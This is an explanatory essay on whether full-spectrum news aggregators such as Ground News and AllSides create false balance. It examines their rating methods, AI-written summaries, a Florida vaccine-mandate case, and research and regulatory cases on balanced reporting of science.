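# False Balance in AI News Aggregation: Whether Showing Every Perspective Misrepresents Unequal Factual Claims

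## What full-spectrum news aggregation is and what false balance means

A news aggregator is a service that collects other publishers' news and arranges or summarises it. Most aggregators sort by topic or popularity. A few sort by politics, splitting the coverage of a story into left, centre and right and promising the reader every side. This way of presenting news is full-spectrum framing. Two prominent services that use it are AllSides, which launched in 2012, and Ground News, whose tagline is "See every side of every news story." Ground News had just under eight million visits in July 2025, according to a traffic estimate in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article "The Business of Balance" (2025), and its app reached first place among free news apps on the App Store that spring.

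The companies argue that readers who see all the coverage can get past the bias of any one outlet and judge for themselves. Critics worry that a layout designed to be fair to political sides will also make well-supported and poorly supported factual claims look equally credible, a fault usually called false balance. Whether these services create false balance depends largely on what they do to an article before a reader sees it and on what their labels measure.

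### From article to screen

Ground News is a convenient example because it has described most of its steps. It first collects articles from more than 40,000 outlets, according to CJR, or more than 50,000, according to the company. Software then merges the articles about the same event into a single story.

Next, every article gets a slant rating, a label that places it on a left-to-right political scale. According to Ground News' *Our Approach to Media Bias*, the company uses seven labels, from Far Left to Far Right, and chooses one by averaging three outside firms' ratings of the publisher. An article therefore gets its publisher's label whatever it contains. A dry report of a press conference and an angry column from the same publisher would ordinarily get the same label.

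Then a language model writes a summary. One of Ground News's methods was a feature called Frames, introduced in 2023, which typically took two widely read sources each from the left, the centre and the right and wrote bullet points for each side. *How We're Using AI to Help You See the Full Story* (2023) explains that the company deliberately did not ask for neutral summaries, because it wanted to preserve differences in wording and emphasis. It wanted the model to work like a grammatical tool "rather than an arbiter of truth". If both articles on one side left out an awkward fact, that side's summary would probably leave it out too.

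The last step is display, which differs between services. Ground News shows a coloured bar whose segments grow with the number of left, centre and right outlets that ran the story. AllSides, whose summaries are written by human staff, features one article each from the left, centre and right for every story. Neither layout changes with the strength of the evidence behind the claims.

### The Florida vaccine story

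On September 3, 2025, Florida's surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, announced that the state would work to end its vaccine mandates, the rules in every US state that require children to have certain vaccinations before they attend school. According to CJR, the top item on Ground News that afternoon had the headline "Florida becomes first state to end all vaccine mandates for schools," with no publisher's name next to it. Readers saw a blue, white and red graph titled "bias distribution" and a handful of AI-written bullet points. They had to click and scroll to reach a list of 69 source articles, of which 55 percent came from centre outlets such as CNBC, 37 percent from left-leaning ones such as the Associated Press (AP), and 5 percent from right-leaning ones such as the New York Post. Ground News also rated each outlet's factuality, or how accurate its reporting has been, but only paying subscribers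 could see the ratings.

That is roughly 38 centre articles, 25 or 26 from the left and three or four from the right. A reader might take the thin right-hand segment to mean that the case for ending mandates is weak, or that right-leaning outlets mostly ignored the story. The graph is evidence only for the second reading, and weak evidence, because outlets reprint each other. A later version of the item, Ground News' *Florida Will End All State Vaccine Requirements, State Surgeon General Says*, listed 340 articles. The first was a report from KOB 4, an Albuquerque station, with a note that 38 other sources had reposted it.

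Political labels are also a poor guide to views on vaccines, so including a right-leaning outlet does not ensure that the case against mandates is included. AllSides' *Florida to End Childhood Vaccine Requirements* (2025) put BBC News in the centre, CBS News on the left and Fox News on the right. Fox's coverage included its senior medical analyst, Marc Siegel, who called building community immunity through vaccines "responsible public health". In the 340-article version on Ground News, an outlet labelled Lean Right reported that the plan was too radical even for President Trump. WLRN's *Florida's plan to end vaccine mandates hits a road bump* (2026) reported that Gayle Harrell, a Republican, was among those who opposed a bill to widen exemptions when it reached the Florida Senate, and that she brought up the state's measles outbreak.

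The headline was wrong. AP's *Florida plans to become first state to eliminate all childhood vaccine mandates* (2025), a wire report from the same day, used the correct verb, "plans". Four days later the state health department said that the change would probably not take effect for 90 days, and that it would cover only chickenpox and a few other illnesses unless lawmakers went further. That news was first in the list of sources in the 340-article version, below an AI-written bullet stating that Florida "will eliminate all vaccine mandates". By the end of April 2026 the effort seemed to have stalled, according to KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*. The health department tried again with a narrower rule, but paused that too in October 2026 after opponents filed a legal petition (Pedersen, 2026, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine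 mandates*). No slant rating could have caught the headline's error, because it favored neither the left nor the right.

### Who makes the labels

The three firms that supply Ground News's slant ratings all base their outlet ratings on human judgement, so Ground News's description of these sources as algorithms is misleading. The firms also ask their judges different things.

AllSides measures how Americans perceive an outlet. In an editorial review, six to nine people from the left, centre and right look through its recent work, and each picks a number between −6 (farthest left) and +6 (farthest right). In a blind survey, members of the public rate headlines and articles with all signs of their source removed, and AllSides averages the answers across political groups. A small change in an outlet's average can change its category. AllSides' *AP's Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely*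 (2026) reports that the AP moved from Left to Lean Left in May 2026 because its average went from −3.02 to −2.93. AllSides does not rate accuracy because, it says, left and right often disagree about what is true, and it is not "a Ministry of Truth".

Ad Fontes Media rates accuracy on a separate axis from bias. Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues describe the procedure in *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*. At least three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, read the same article and score it for bias, from −42 to +42, and for reliability, from 0 to 64. If their scores fall within eight points of each other, the firm averages them. If not, the analysts discuss the difference, and if they can't resolve it, a second panel takes over. An outlet's rating is a weighted average of its articles' scores, with more weight given to the least reliable and most biased articles. The firm's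 machine-learning model, trained on these ratings, scores about 150,000 articles a day for business customers, but the public chart is still based on the human scores.

The third firm, Media Bias/Fact Check, rates outlets separately for slant and factuality. The slant score runs from −10 to +10 and gives 35 percent of the weight to the economic system an outlet promotes, 35 percent to its social values, and 15 percent each to balance in news reporting and bias in editorials. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives the example of an outlet that scores −2.5, −7.5, −5 and 0 on these measures, for a total of about −4.25, or Left-Center. The factuality score runs from 0 (best) to 10 and combines failed fact checks (40 percent), sourcing (25 percent), openness about ownership, funding and authorship (25 percent), and one-sidedness (10 percent). An outlet that scores 4, 6, 7 and 6 on these gets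 5.45, or Mixed.

Slant and factuality are measured against different reference points. Ad Fontes defines its bias categories by the policy positions of current US elected officials, so the middle moves when those positions change, but the effectiveness of a measles vaccine does not. An outlet can therefore be strongly slanted and accurate, or in the middle and unreliable. Otero and colleagues point out that content which balances far-left against far-right arguments can score near zero on bias and still score low on reliability. People do confuse the two measures. In 2023 a critic complained that the Ad Fontes chart put Russell Brand closer to "unbiased" than The Washington Post, and the journalism site Poynter (2023) published a reply explaining that a position in the middle of the bias axis does not indicate reliability.

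Media Bias/Fact Check includes one-sidedness in its factuality rating, and an outlet has to present "all sides equally" to get the best mark for it. An outlet with the worst mark for one-sidedness and the best marks on everything else would score 1.0 and drop from Very High to High. The rating therefore gives outlets a small reward for equal treatment, even on questions where the evidence is unequal.

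A larger limitation is that both ratings, as Ground News uses them, describe outlets, while a reader of the Florida item needed to know about specific claims. An outlet's high factuality score is a reason to expect that a given sentence it publishes is true, but it doesn't mean that the sentence has been checked.

### False balance

False balance means presenting opposing claims in a way that makes the evidence for them seem much more evenly matched than it is. The usual example is news coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Many reports treated the idea that it causes autism as a dispute between two credible camps, although the evidence against a link was always far stronger than the evidence for one.

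A page can print a weak claim without creating false balance if it adds that hardly any researcher in the field accepts it, because the reader then gets a roughly accurate sense of the gap in support. Giving claims equal space is not false balance either if they have about equal support. A page can also make the opposite error by presenting an active scientific dispute as settled, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

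False balance often comes from an effort to avoid bias. An editor can treat two candidates fairly by giving them equal time, but doing the same for two answers to a medical question may misinform the audience, because each answer should get coverage in proportion to the evidence for it.

By this test, the Florida item is not a clear case of false balance. Three of the four AI-written bullets in the 340-article version reported warnings or condemnation from paediatricians, health experts and other critics, and none cast doubt on vaccines. Ladapo's supporters could fairly complain that the summary hardly gave his reasons.

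### Four things a "perspective" can be

False balance is possible only where evidence can favour one side, which is not the case for much of what aggregators present as perspectives. Ground News' *Florida's Vaccine Mandate Removal*, a related item with 36 articles, contains four kinds of statement in a few lines of AI-written text.

One is the factual claim, a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. According to one bullet, the "CDC credits vaccines with preventing 508 million illnesses and 32 million hospitalizations". The bullet doesn't give a time period or a population, which makes this figure from the federal public health agency hard to check, but the figure can still be right or wrong. If a page placed it beside someone's assertion that vaccines prevent hardly any illness, in the same type, readers would get a badly distorted picture of the evidence. Accurate attribution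 wouldn't prevent this false balance, because every sentence on the page could be true as a report of what someone said.

The item also includes a prediction from public health experts, who warn that Florida's move "could set a precedent, risking outbreaks like the Texas measles surge". Nobody can check a forecast in advance, but evidence can make it more or less likely, and the same bullet includes some: more than 750 cases in Texas, and a 95 percent vaccination rate as the level needed for containment. Treating "outbreaks will follow" and "nothing will happen" equally can therefore mislead too, though the difference in support is harder to state than it is for an established fact. The support also varies within the prediction, because it is well supported that lower vaccination means more measles, while the claim that other states will copy Florida is closer to a guess.

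An interpretation is a claim about what the facts amount to. The item's opening line describes the decision as "aligning with federal vaccine skepticism". Another writer could describe the same events as a revival of parental rights, and no study would settle which description is better. Evidence still constrains interpretations, since the first description would be wrong if Florida's officials had nothing in common with federal ones. Treating two interpretations equally misleads readers about the evidence only when one depends on a factual premise that is false or much weaker than the other's.

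A value judgement is a view about what is good or what people should do. Ladapo called the mandates "immoral" and said that "Every last one of them is wrong and drips with disdain and slavery". Months later, WLRN reported that he had framed the matter as one of "right and wrong" and of parents' rights. Measles figures cannot refute the belief that a state may not compel a parent, though they may change how much a person will give up for that principle. Printing that belief beside the opposing one, that protecting other people's children comes first, does not misstate any evidence. Otero and colleagues also distinguish the "rightness" or "wrongness" of an opinion from the truth of something stated as fact.

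Some statements can be read as either value judgements or factual claims. The 36-article item includes a report that Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said that not having mandates "seems to be the better approach". If he meant that it shows more respect for parents, he was making a value judgement, and an opposing one can fairly get equal space. If he meant that more children get vaccinated when nobody forces them, he was making a factual claim, and research on mandates could count heavily against it. Whether equal treatment is fair therefore depends on his meaning, which the outlet's place on a left-to-right scale doesn't show.

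## The case for showing every side and letting readers judge

AllSides argues that readers who compare coverage will end up better informed than readers who rely on any one organisation to tell them what is true. It accepts that news outlets sometimes spread clear falsehoods, and defenders of showing every side do not usually argue that all sides are equally right.

John Gable, who founded AllSides with Scott McDonald, had worked on Republican campaigns and then at Netscape, which made an early web browser. In CJR's *Bias Busters* (2025), he complained that search engines and social media had manipulated people's thinking "horribly", and said of AllSides, "We're bringing power back to regular people to think for themselves." Harleen Kaur, a former aerospace engineer who co-founded and runs Ground News, told CJR that each news event "shatters into competing narratives" before it reaches the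 public. She found it "unimaginable" that people had no simple way to assess the facts.

Kaur and Gable want somewhat different things. Kaur wants to help readers assess facts, and Ground News sells them factuality ratings. Gable told CJR that "Truth does not solve the problem of misinformation," because psychology and people's ability to talk to each other matter at least as much as the information. AllSides takes the purer version of the position that readers should see every side and judge for themselves, and has published a detailed defence of it.

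### Why AllSides refuses to filter

AllSides argues that nobody is reliable enough to decide for everyone else what is true. Reporters are not experts on everything they cover, and their politics can affect which stories they believe. AllSides gives examples from outlets on both sides. The New York Times falsely reported that a rioter at the US Capitol had hit a police officer with a fire extinguisher, and the claim ended up in Donald Trump's impeachment papers. A New York Post reporter resigned after a false story that migrant children were getting copies of Kamala Harris's book at taxpayers' expense.

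Mistakes like these do more harm when a large platform enforces them. Twitter blocked links to a story about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, and Facebook removed posts suggesting that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Both companies later reversed these decisions. AllSides grants that some institutions may be right 99 percent of the time, but it would not let any of them, including itself, decide what is true.

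The lab leak is probably the best of these examples. Nobody had established where the virus came from, so editors who treated the theory as debunked made an open dispute look settled, which is the opposite error to false balance. AllSides goes too far when it groups the theory with ideas that "later proved to be true". The question was still open enough in April 2025 for Henry Brechter, its editor-in-chief, to write a post titled "Did COVID-19 Leak From a Chinese Lab?", which appears on AllSides' *Facts and Fact Checking* page. Even so, the evidence had not ruled the theory out, and that was enough reason to show it to readers.

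The fire extinguisher story is a worse example, because comparing outlets might not have exposed the error. According to AllSides, other outlets repeated the story endlessly. A reader who sees several outlets repeat the same mistake will probably trust it more. Comparing outlets works well for catching errors that one side has a reason to dispute, but catching other errors requires checking the claim itself.

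The examples from Twitter and Facebook also involve removing claims, a much stronger step than commenting on them. If a platform wrongly deletes an article, readers can't discover the mistake by reading it. If the platform leaves the article up with a note that the evidence is weak, readers can read both and disagree with the note. A wrong note can still mislead people, but AllSides' argument from fallibility is stronger against deletion than against notes.

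AllSides tries to make everyone's bias visible rather than rely on a neutral referee. Julie Mastrine, its director of marketing and media bias, told Poynter (2021) that "Unbiased news doesn't exist" and that the problem is outlets that hide their leanings. AllSides applies this to its own staff. At an editorial meeting that CJR's reporter attended, the editors introduced themselves by home town and political lean. The company also has someone with different politics review whatever an employee writes. This review is a good way to catch loaded wording but is less reliable for factual errors, since people who disagree about politics can easily believe the same false report.

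### What one side leaves out

An article can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a newspaper reports that burglaries rose 20 percent last month but doesn't mention that they are still at half of last year's level. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but a reader who saw only that article would get the wrong idea. A rival paper that wanted to defend the mayor would have a reason to print the missing number. Partisan outlets are motivated to find what their opponents left out, so a reader who sees both sides is more likely to learn what each omitted.

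As one example, AllSides says it posted all perspectives on the claim that Trump told people to drink bleach. At a briefing in April 2020, Trump wondered aloud whether doctors could use disinfectant "by injection inside". A reader who saw only the bleach version would have the quotation wrong, and one who saw only complaints about biased reporters might not learn that he had said anything odd. A reader who saw both, preferably with a transcript, could work out what happened.

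AllSides also worries that whole stories go unreported. Its *What the Media Missed* (2026) and *A Tired Trump and an Immigrant Murderer* (2026) each list a week's under-reported stories from across the spectrum, and the second has a heading "What The Left Missed". Ground News has a similar feed called Blindspot, which the political scientist Curtis Bram tested on subscribers in 2024. AllSides argues that reading only centrist outlets doesn't solve the problem, because they can omit important perspectives from both ends. Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the Los Angeles Times, had a similar aim when he promised "no more echo chamber".

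This is a strong argument, because nobody can weigh evidence they haven't seen. But a list of who published what doesn't show why an outlet left a story out. Its editors may have ignored the story because it embarrassed their side, or they may have looked into it and failed to confirm it.

AllSides usually displays three articles in a "Headline Roundup", comparing news with news and opinion with opinion. According to its step-by-step guide (AllSides, 2026), if one side hasn't covered a story, the editors sometimes publish a "lopsided" roundup without it and describe the disparity. They also avoid letting a single outlier represent an entire side. Both rules are sensible, and both adjust the display to how many outlets are making a point. The guide has no similar rule for a side with plenty of coverage but little evidence.

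### Mill's argument for hearing the other side

AllSides appeals to "numerous academic texts" to support its opposition to censorship but doesn't name any. The classic text against censorship is *On Liberty* (1859), in which the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to express even opinions that nearly everyone rejects.

Mill argues that an unpopular opinion may be true, in which case suppressing it keeps people in error, and anyone who is certain that it's false is assuming their own infallibility. It may be partly true, which Mill thought was the most common case, and then the popular opinion needs it to supply what is missing. Even if the unpopular opinion is completely false, Mill thinks people need to hear it, because a belief that is never challenged becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth". People hold such a belief as a prejudice, without understanding the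 reasons for it, and eventually lose track of what it means.

The last case matters most for false balance because it is a reason to show readers false claims. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," Mill writes. If you can't answer the other side's reasons, or don't know what they are, you have no ground for preferring your own opinion. He adds that you have to hear those reasons from people who believe them and will "do their very utmost for them", not just from your own teachers with the refutations attached.

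Someone who knows only that experts reject the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism may be stuck when a friend describes a child whose symptoms appeared soon after the injection. Someone who has already met that argument and learned the evidence against it can explain that the friend's story is weak evidence, because signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children get the vaccine, and large studies found no higher rate of autism among vaccinated children. By Mill's argument, the second person understands the truth better.

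His argument also favours some designs over others. A page that links to articles by people who hold each view is close to what he wanted. A few AI-written bullet points per side are further from it, because nobody is trying their hardest to defend a view. The second person in the vaccine example also learned both the objection and the answer to it, while three articles published on the same day by reporters who haven't read each other's work may contain neither.

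Much of what Mill wrote is awkward for a service that only shows the sides. He argued that on any subject where opinions can differ, finding the truth means striking a balance between "two sets of conflicting reasons". He meant weighing them, and one side often outweighs the other. He made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. AllSides suggests that where a falsehood is clear, others can share the opposing data and "let it speak for itself", but Mill thought that hardly any facts could "tell their own story" and that somebody usually has to explain them. He also expected the number of undisputed doctrines to keep growing as humanity improved, which he thought was good even though it would deprive people of useful practice.

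Mill also does not object to telling readers which side has the better evidence. He says that merely feeling sure of a doctrine is not an assumption of infallibility. People assume infallibility when they settle the matter on everyone else's behalf and keep them from hearing the opposing case. An editor who prints the contrary case in full and adds that the evidence is heavily against it still lets readers hear that case. Mill therefore gives AllSides good reasons to include unpopular claims, but no reason to omit how well supported they are.

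### Readers who distrust the press

Even a correct verdict is of little use to readers who distrust its source. In Pew Research Center polling cited by CJR, the share of US adults with at least some trust in national news organisations fell from 76 percent in 2016 to 56 percent in 2025. In a 2024 Pew poll, 77 percent thought news organisations tend to favour one side. A reader who thinks this way may dismiss a fact-check as biased too, but might be willing to compare Fox News with CBS. "The reader just wants to decide for themselves," Mastrine told CJR.

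She was referring to another Pew finding, from early 2022. Pew asked 9,388 US adults and 11,889 working journalists whether journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage. *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of 'bothsidesism'* reports that 76 percent of the public said yes, against 44 percent of journalists. Fifty-five percent of journalists said that every side does not always deserve equal coverage, compared with 22 percent of the public.

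The breakdown fits AllSides' argument fairly well. Support for equal coverage was 84 percent among adults with little or no trust in the news and 66 percent among those with the most trust. It was also higher among Republicans and Republican leaners (87 percent) than among Democrats and Democratic leaners (68 percent). Jackie Spinner, a journalism teacher, concluded that people who want equal coverage suspect the mainstream media of under-representing their side and "don't believe we are being fair" (*In this generation of whataboutism*, 2022). This plausibly explains part of the pattern, but it can't explain all of it, because two-thirds of the most trusting adults also wanted equal coverage.

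The survey measured what people want from journalists, not whether equal coverage leaves readers with more accurate beliefs. A large majority in favour of equal coverage also doesn't make two claims equally likely to be true. The question didn't distinguish facts from values, so one person might have answered with abortion in mind and another with vaccine safety. Someone who wants equal time for both views on abortion may not want it for the idea that vaccines cause autism. Pew did not ask respondents how they would treat a claim they knew to be false.

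Journalists' answers also varied with their audience's politics and their concern about made-up news. Among those who said their outlet's audience leaned right, 57 percent supported always striving for equal coverage, compared with 30 percent of those who said it leaned left. Of the journalists who called made-up news a very big problem, 59 percent said that not every side always deserves equal coverage, compared with 46 percent of those who were less worried. The gap between journalists and the public therefore doesn't simply reflect a difference in how well they understand evidence.

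The evidence that distrustful readers will accept a comparison is thin. AllSides says its own surveys find an audience split evenly between left, right and centre, and a survey of 304 readers that Ground News gave CJR showed a similar spread. These figures suggest that people of different politics will use such services, which is more than most news outlets can claim, but not that they change their minds. Left, right and centre columns also make it easy for readers to find news that fits their biases, and Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who founded FactCheck.org, suspects that people who ask for unbiased news really want "news consistent with my own biases".

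Some users may also mistake a comparison of coverage for a judgment about which claims are true. In an advertisement for Ground News, the left-wing commentator Adam Conover described the service as a way to "make sure you're getting the real truth", and people who hear that may reasonably assume that somebody has checked the claims.

### What AllSides does about false articles

AllSides' *News Curation Principles*, updated in April 2025, describes how its editors choose articles. They pick equal amounts from the left, centre and right each day. They aim to reflect "the media as it is" while giving room to ignored viewpoints, and they label news, opinion and analysis. Software from Perigon helps find articles, but an editor reviews each one before it reaches the main feed. Gable and Brechter (2025), in *How the AllSides News Team Uses AI*, add that AI occasionally drafts roundup summaries,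 which editors then verify and edit.

AllSides does not fact-check everything it lists. If false or misleading information turns up in the feed, its policy is to notify readers by "subsequently posting articles that contradict or correct the erroneous information".

Showing every side can work well for developing news. If Monday's article gives an early casualty count and Tuesday's gives a better one, most readers will understand that the second replaces the first. The original also stays available, so nobody can accuse AllSides of hiding it. Other publishers do the checking, which matters for a small company.

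AllSides has only a weak remedy for a false claim that people already believe. Someone there has to notice the problem, another outlet has to have published a contradicting article, and the people who read the first article have to come back, see the second and connect the two. If 1,000 people read a false article on Monday and 300 of them see the reply on Thursday, AllSides has given the other 700 no reason to change their minds. Alice Sheehan, its chief financial officer, wrote for AllSides (2026) that many people are content to catch up on the big issues once a day or even once a week, and that the app therefore sends one notification a day. That is considerate, but it means many readers will miss any given follow-up.

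Even readers who see both articles may not realise that one corrects the other. If the false article came from a right-leaning outlet and the reply comes from a left-leaning one, the political labels make the correction look like one more partisan disagreement. Under the policy, a contradiction counts the same as a correction, although readers learn from a contradiction only that somebody disagrees.

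AllSides handles its own errors differently, promising to correct anything false or misleading it publishes "promptly and explicitly with an editor's note". It can't rewrite another publisher's article, but it could put a similar note next to the link, for example "The state health department has since said that the rule covers only four vaccines", with the source attached. That would reach everyone who opened the page from then on, without removing anything.

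Such a note would require AllSides to judge some factual claims, which it already does occasionally. On its fact-checking page, AllSides invites readers to submit suspicious claims and promises that staff will investigate and reply personally. It also publishes a series called Misinformation Watch and is building a "Media Literacy Mode", which would remind readers to ask questions such as "Is this fact, opinion or something else?" That might help readers notice factual claims, though they would still have to find out for themselves whether the claims were true.

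### AllStances and the question of where to stop

Brechter told CJR in late 2025 that AllSides' system was "too confined to the left/right binary". The company was developing an AI tool called AllStances to move beyond that binary, using software from the Society Library, a nonprofit that works to improve people's relationship to information. The tool would present "all stances" on any subject in the news, or "Maybe ten max", as Brechter said while thinking aloud. It would also gather the available research data, history and precedent.

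AllSides appears not to have launched the tool by early December 2026. The company didn't include it in the list of products it gave that January in *The Information Crisis is Bigger Than the News* (AllSides, 2026), and Gable didn't mention it in April when he announced a "new phase" for the company during a fundraising round (AllSides, 2026).

Opinions on Florida's vaccine mandates did not divide neatly into left and right, so a tool that sorted arguments by content could be useful there. It could separate parents who object to compulsion from parents who think vaccines are dangerous. Showing research data next to the arguments would be a bigger improvement, if the data were linked to the specific claims they bear on. But showing more stances can also make false balance worse. If a page on whether the MMR vaccine causes autism gave ten answers equal space, the well-supported one would get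 a tenth of it.

Brechter said the team had discussed where to draw the line, and asked whether they wanted the tool to be able to argue for "the most horrible things you can imagine". Mill might have said yes, at least on moral subjects. He thought that if an important truth had no opponents, people should imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent. AllSides is more cautious, and says in its editorial philosophy, which Brechter signed, that it avoids content that advocates slavery, genocide or violence against people because of their identity.

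That rule excludes some values but leaves every factual claim eligible, however weak the evidence for it. A limit of ten stances would make this harder to sustain, because on a topic with more than ten, a person or program would have to choose which to drop. Brechter didn't say whether that choice would depend on how many people hold a view, how much it differs from the others or how well the evidence supports it.

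## The case that equal display misstates unequal evidence

Critics of full-spectrum framing mostly accept that readers should be able to find unpopular claims. They object to a page that gives a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one the same kind of box and leaves it at that. They think such a page misinforms readers even if it quotes everyone correctly. The argument goes roughly like this:

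1. Readers reasonably take the position and space that a page gives a claim as a sign of how important and how well supported it is.
2. A slant label describes a source's politics, not whether its claim is true.
3. A page that gives unequal claims equal positions, with only slant labels beside them, therefore suggests that they have similar support and does nothing to correct the suggestion.
4. So the page communicates something false, even when every sentence on it is accurately attributed.

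### What readers can infer from a layout

A story's position fairly obviously communicates its importance, since that is what front pages are for, but it is less obvious that position also communicates how well supported the story is. Newspapers put football results on the front page, and readers don't generally conclude that those results are better documented than a story on page nine.

When a page sets two answers to the same question next to each other, readers may assume that both are credible, even if each is reported accurately. Suppose a doctor tells a patient with appendicitis only that some people have surgery and some drink herbal tea. Both statements may be true, but the patient will still assume that tea is a serious option, because a doctor who knew it was useless would have said so.

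That inference works only because the patient thinks the doctor chose what to mention. A reader who knows that AllSides looks for a left, a centre and a right article on every story has less reason to infer anything about the evidence from the three boxes, since the template would produce them regardless. The argument is stronger against a newspaper reporter, who decides each time whom to quote, than against a fixed layout. It is somewhat stronger for readers who arrive from a search engine or an advertisement and don't know how the template works. Experiments are needed to show how many readers draw the inference.

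Displaying a claim doesn't endorse it, as defenders can point out, but the critics' case doesn't depend on endorsement. Terzian's *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* describes false balance as wrongly portraying a conflict of views as "a dispute between epistemic equals", meaning that both sides have equally good grounds. A page can do that while staying neutral about who is right, and strict neutrality is usually how it happens. Defenders can compare the page to a library, which shelves astrology near astronomy without vouching for horoscopes, but the comparison fits a whole shelf better than it fits three articles. A librarian who answered a question about the planets by handing over one astronomy book and one astrology book, without comment, would be giving bad help.

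### What a slant label leaves out

The claim about labels is close to true by definition, because AllSides measures perceived politics and does not rate accuracy. But a label can be indirect evidence of accuracy when an outlet reports something awkward for its own side, since people rarely invent stories that hurt their allies. For example, a Lean Right outlet reported that Florida's vaccine plan was too radical even for Trump. To make this inference, however, a reader has to combine the label with the content of the claim, and most claims suit the side that makes them.

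CJR made the same criticism of Ground News in 2025, arguing that the truth of a story depends on "how near it comes to reality", not on how much it differs from other coverage, and that a graph of left, centre and right outlets measures only the coverage. CJR concluded that because Ground News charges for its factuality ratings, the vast majority of its readers see stories only in terms of which way the coverage leans, and the service leaves media literacy up to them.

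The criticism of the graph seems right. The claim about the vast majority is an inference, since Ground News would not tell CJR how many subscribers it has. Still, it would be surprising if most users of a free app paid. CJR also argued that better news requires hiring and training journalists, and that aggregating other people's articles and adding bias ratings is "just cheaper". This objection is weaker, because a cheap comparison can still be useful to a reader who would otherwise have seen one article, and an aggregator could hire reporters without fixing its layout.

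The conclusion depends on the claims on the page having unequal support. Critics sometimes take this for granted, but somebody has to show it case by case.

### Climate change in four newspapers

The best-known attempt to show that equal display misstates unequal evidence, Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004), predates AI news aggregators. It studied how four leading US newspapers (the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post) covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. A database search found 3,543 news articles, excluding opinion pieces. Boykoff and Boykoff took a random sample of 636 and coded how each article treated the human contribution to warming and how it treated decisions about what to do. In a trial run, the two coders agreed 93 percent of the time.

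The human contribution to warming came up in 340 articles. Of these, 179 (52.65 percent) gave "roughly equal attention" to the views that humans were contributing and that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming. Another 35.29 percent presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution, 6.18 percent emphasised doubt about it, and 5.88 percent presented only the case for a human contribution. Boykoff and Boykoff compared this coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and found a statistically significant difference in every year from 1990 on.

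One of their examples shows how an article can quote someone accurately and still mislead. In 1995 a Washington Post article reported the fears of the president of the Maldives, a low-lying island country, and then quoted Piers Corbyn of a London weather-forecasting firm. Corbyn said that there was "no evidence for global warming" and that by 2000 people would probably see the greenhouse theory as the scientific gaffe of the century. Nobody disputes that he said this, but a reader could easily have taken his view for one of two main positions among scientists.

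Boykoff and Boykoff also cite the explanation that reporters do this because the typical journalist has neither the time nor the expertise to check a scientific claim, so balance becomes "a surrogate for validity checks". The same explanation fits an aggregator with a small staff and thousands of stories.

The study coded what newspapers printed and did not test what readers believed afterwards. Its standard for judging coverage is also less secure for the early years. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, said that the warming up to then could be largely natural, and the panel did not find a "discernible" human influence until its second report, completed in 1995. Some of the balanced articles from the early 1990s may therefore have been closer to the evidence than the overall figure suggests. That explanation no longer held by 2001, but the gap between the coverage and the science remained.

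*Journalistic Balancing Act?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, replied that Boykoff and Boykoff were "essentially making a case for censorship". CEI is a free-market group that the two had named among the lobbies influencing US climate policy. The study's own categories are a good answer to the charge. Boykoff and Boykoff judged that the coverage closest to the science was the 35.29 percent that included both sides and made clear which had more support, rather than the 5.88 percent that left the sceptics out.

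Newspapers can evidently change this without a rule from outside. Max Boykoff later found that balanced coverage of this kind had fallen by 2005 and 2006, to the point where the papers no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus, according to Discover's *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*

### The BBC's science review and the Lawson interview

Broadcasters had the same problem. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, published a review by the geneticist Steve Jones of the impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's science coverage. Jones thought that the coverage was generally good but that programme-makers applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and so gave fringe opinions too much attention. He imagined a programme in which a mathematician says that two plus two is four, an opponent insists that it's five, and the presenter concludes that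 the answer is something like four and a half but the debate goes on.

When two people disagree about a fact and one of them has all the evidence, moving to the middle takes the audience further from the truth. This differs from a disagreement about a price, where the middle is often a sensible guess.

On August 10, 2017, BBC radio's *Today* programme interviewed Nigel Lawson, a former Chancellor of the Exchequer who campaigned against climate policies. Lawson said that official figures showed the world's average temperature had fallen slightly over the previous ten years, and that the IPCC had found no increase in extreme weather. Both statements were wrong, and the presenter did not challenge them. In April 2018 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, ruled that the BBC had broken the requirement to report news with due accuracy.

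The breach was the failure to challenge Lawson's statements. A presenter with the temperature record to hand could have interviewed him and complied with the rule. Whether false statements are challenged is also a useful test for an aggregator, because a page of three linked articles has no presenter to do it. A rival article can correct a false statement if it happens to address the same claim. If it covers a different part of the story, the statement goes unanswered even though the page looks balanced.

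### Gerken on balance and reliability

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken treats the problem as a clash between two principles that most journalists would accept. Under Balanced Reporting, science reporters should present opposing hypotheses "in a manner that does not favor any one of them". Under Reliable Reporting, they should report the most reliably based hypotheses and avoid unreliable ones. When a reliable hypothesis has an unreliable rival, a reporter can't follow both principles, because presenting the two hypotheses without favor means reporting the unreliable one.

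Gerken thinks that dropping balance whenever it conflicts with reliability goes too far, because science depends on people attacking accepted views from many directions. A strict ban on poorly supported hypotheses would keep new, untested ideas out of the news. It would also rule out debunking articles, which have to describe a myth to refute it.

Gerken objects to one part of each principle. Balanced Reporting tells reporters not to favour any side, which he says encourages people to confuse a social controversy with a scientific one, and Reliable Reporting bans any mention of weak hypotheses. He replaces the demand for neutrality with a requirement to report opposing hypotheses, whenever feasible, in a way that reflects "the nature and strength of their respective scientific justifications". He calls the result Epistemically Balanced Reporting. It doesn't oblige reporters to include a weak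 view, but it applies once they have decided to include one.

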